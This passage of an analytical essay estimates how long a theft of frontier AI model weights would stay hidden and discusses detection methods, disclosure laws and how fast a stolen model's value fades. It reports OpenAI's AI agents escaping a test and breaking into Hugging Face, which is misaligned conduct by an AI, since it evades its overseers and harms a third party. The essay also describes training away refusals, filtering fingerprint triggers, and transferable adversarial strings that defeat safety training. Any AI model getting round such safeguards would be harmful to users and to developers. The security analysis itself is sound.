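RAND's advice includes keeping weights on as few systems as possible and limiting who can reach them. Only a handful of companies have frontier weights to protect, so they can watch the files more closely than Boeing could watch hundreds of thousands of documents. But developers also sell access to their models through cloud companies. When the weights are stored in a cloud company's data centre, the developer depends on that company to notice an intruder, much as APT10's victims depended on their service providers.

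### Could anyone recognise a stolen model?

People have recognised a leaked model before. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Others noticed that its answers resembled those of a model whose weights the French company Mistral had not released. Within days Mistral's chief executive confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked a watermarked copy of an old Mistral model. People identified the leak quickly because the leaker had posted the model publicly.

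Researchers have since made this kind of recognition more systematic. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) used as few as eight questions to identify which of 42 model versions was answering, and was right more than 95% of the time. A tester needs only the answers, so the method could work on a chatbot whose owner keeps the weights private. It works best on models the tester already knows.

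Another approach compares many answers statistically. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) checked 31 commercial services that claimed to run models published by Meta. In 11 cases the answers did not match those from Meta's own weights. The test can detect changes as small as compression, which is useful to a customer but much less useful to a developer looking for a thief, because a stolen model that had been compressed or retrained would also fail to match.

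A developer can also plant a fingerprint by training the model to give a particular reply to a secret phrase. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Xu et al., 2024) found that such fingerprints could survive further training. But the developer has to plant the fingerprint before the theft, and a thief who suspects one exists can filter what users type.

Distillation makes all of this harder to interpret. A Chinese chatbot that resembles Claude may contain Claude's weights, or its makers may have trained it on Claude's answers. IBTimes UK points out that similar answers don't prove even distillation. Comparing the weights directly would provide stronger evidence, but developers are becoming less willing to publish them. The journalists Luz Ding and Mark Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released the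 latest version of its main model without the weights.

None of these methods helps if the thief never lets outsiders query the model. The methods would probably expose a careless company sooner than an intelligence agency.

### Three estimates

How long a theft stays hidden depends mainly on who notices it and what they do next.

Suppose first that the developer notices the theft and announces it. Mandiant's figures suggest that noticing spies takes about four months, or around 13 months for the most careful groups. A developer with good monitoring might need only two weeks. Announcing the theft could then take days. In July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed a break-in within a week, before it knew that the intruders were OpenAI's AI agents, which had escaped from a test (Satter (2026), in *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing*). Investigating a theft by a state might add up to five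 months. The total is between one and 18 months, and six months is a reasonable middle guess. That guess may be slightly too long, because Mandiant counts from the intruders' arrival and they might need weeks to reach the weights.

If the developer and the government know about a theft but say nothing until prosecutors file charges, the charged cases are the best guide to how long it would stay hidden. The five cases with a known theft date suggest a wait of two to seven years for a theft by hackers abroad. The wait could be under two years if the thief is an insider within the FBI's reach, as in Ding's case. The upper figure may be too low because thefts that have not yet led to charges are missing from the data, a problem called right truncation.

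A theft that nobody notices could stay hidden indefinitely, though a defector, a leak from the thieves or an opened archive might eventually reveal it. Nortel's earliest losses took 11 or 12 years to become public, even though people inside the company knew about the hackers. An undetected theft could easily stay hidden longer.

| What happens | Main assumptions | Time from theft to publication |
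|---|---|---|
| The developer notices and announces it | two weeks to 13 months to notice, up to five months to announce | 1 to 18 months |
| Those who know stay quiet until charges | hackers abroad, with delays like those in the charged cases | 2 to 7 years |
| Nobody notices | only a leak, a defector or an archive can reveal it | more than 10 years, or never |

We can't tell from the charged cases how likely each of these is. A developer watches a few files closely, so early detection is more likely than it was at Westinghouse. But a state that badly wants frontier weights might send better hackers than the ones who emailed US Steel's staff.

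A developer might also discover an intrusion only after its logs have expired, and be unable to tell whether the intruders copied the weights. It could then truthfully announce the intrusion and say it had no evidence that the weights were stolen, even if they had been.

### Would somebody talk sooner?

Leaks could shorten the delay, since many people at AI companies talk to journalists. Sources told the New York Times about the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI, which the company had decided not to make public. But the story appeared more than a year after OpenAI told its employees about the intrusion at a meeting. After a state theft, the FBI might ask the company to tell only a few investigators and executives. Other employees would then have nothing to leak, and no one could leak a theft that hadn't been noticed.

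Reporting laws have large gaps. Since December 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission has required listed companies to report a hack within four business days of deciding that it is material. The attorney general can delay the report on national security grounds. The company itself decides whether a hack is material, and Alcoa decided that the loss of its emails wasn't. The rule doesn't cover developers without listed shares.

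California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The only theft of weights it mentions is one that leads to death or injury, so a quiet theft by a foreign intelligence service would probably not count. Developers that have signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI have agreed to report a serious breach involving stolen weights to the EU's AI Office within five days. Neither the law nor the code requires the authorities to tell the public promptly, so the public might learn of a theft long after the government does. After the Hugging Face break-in, the Texas congressman Greg Casar called for mandatory disclosure of security incidents.

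Unlike the OPM breach, a theft of weights alone would also leave few people to warn.

Press attention probably helps most in revealing a theft when there are signs of it outside the company. Reporters have written about alleged distillation within weeks because they can investigate accounts, resellers and new Chinese models. Much of that coverage relies on anonymous sources, and IBTimes UK notes that nobody has published logs or training data to support the latest claims. A journalist who heard a rumour of stolen weights would have even less to check it against. Press attention could therefore lead to false reports of theft as well as early reports of real thefts.

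Together these pressures make the first estimate more likely than for a steelmaker. They could cut a wait of several years to one or two, but they do very little to reveal a theft that nobody has detected.

### How fast a stolen model loses its value

How long a theft stays hidden matters less if the stolen model is soon out of date. China's best models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. In January 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, put the average gap since 2023 at seven months. Most of the leading Chinese companies have published their best weights, so the gap is also roughly how long it takes before anyone can download a model as good as a frontier one.

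By that measure, even a prompt announcement would come at about the time the thief's advantage ran out. The median delay in the charged cases, 53 months, is about eight times as long as the gap. If a theft were disclosed after that long, free models would have overtaken the stolen one years earlier.

But the gap could understate the advantage. It compares released models, and a thief might take one that the developer was still testing. It also averages results across many tests, while a thief may want one ability. Luz Ding and Anderson report that Tencent and Moonshot have reduced the offensive hacking abilities of their newest models, and that China's commerce ministry has proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. Anthropic has kept its Mythos Preview model out of general release because of what it can do in cybersecurity. If Chinese and American developers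 hold back such abilities, a free model with the same overall score may not replace a stolen one.

A thief can also train away an old model's refusals and generate unlimited answers for distillation, including the hidden reasoning that US developers now try to protect. The weights could also help in attacking newer models. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023) used open models to find strings of text that defeat safety training, and many of those strings also worked on closed models such as ChatGPT. A stolen model would probably be more useful for developing such attacks than an unrelated open one, particularly if the developer had built its successors in a similar way. That could make it worth keeping for years after free models outperform it on every test.
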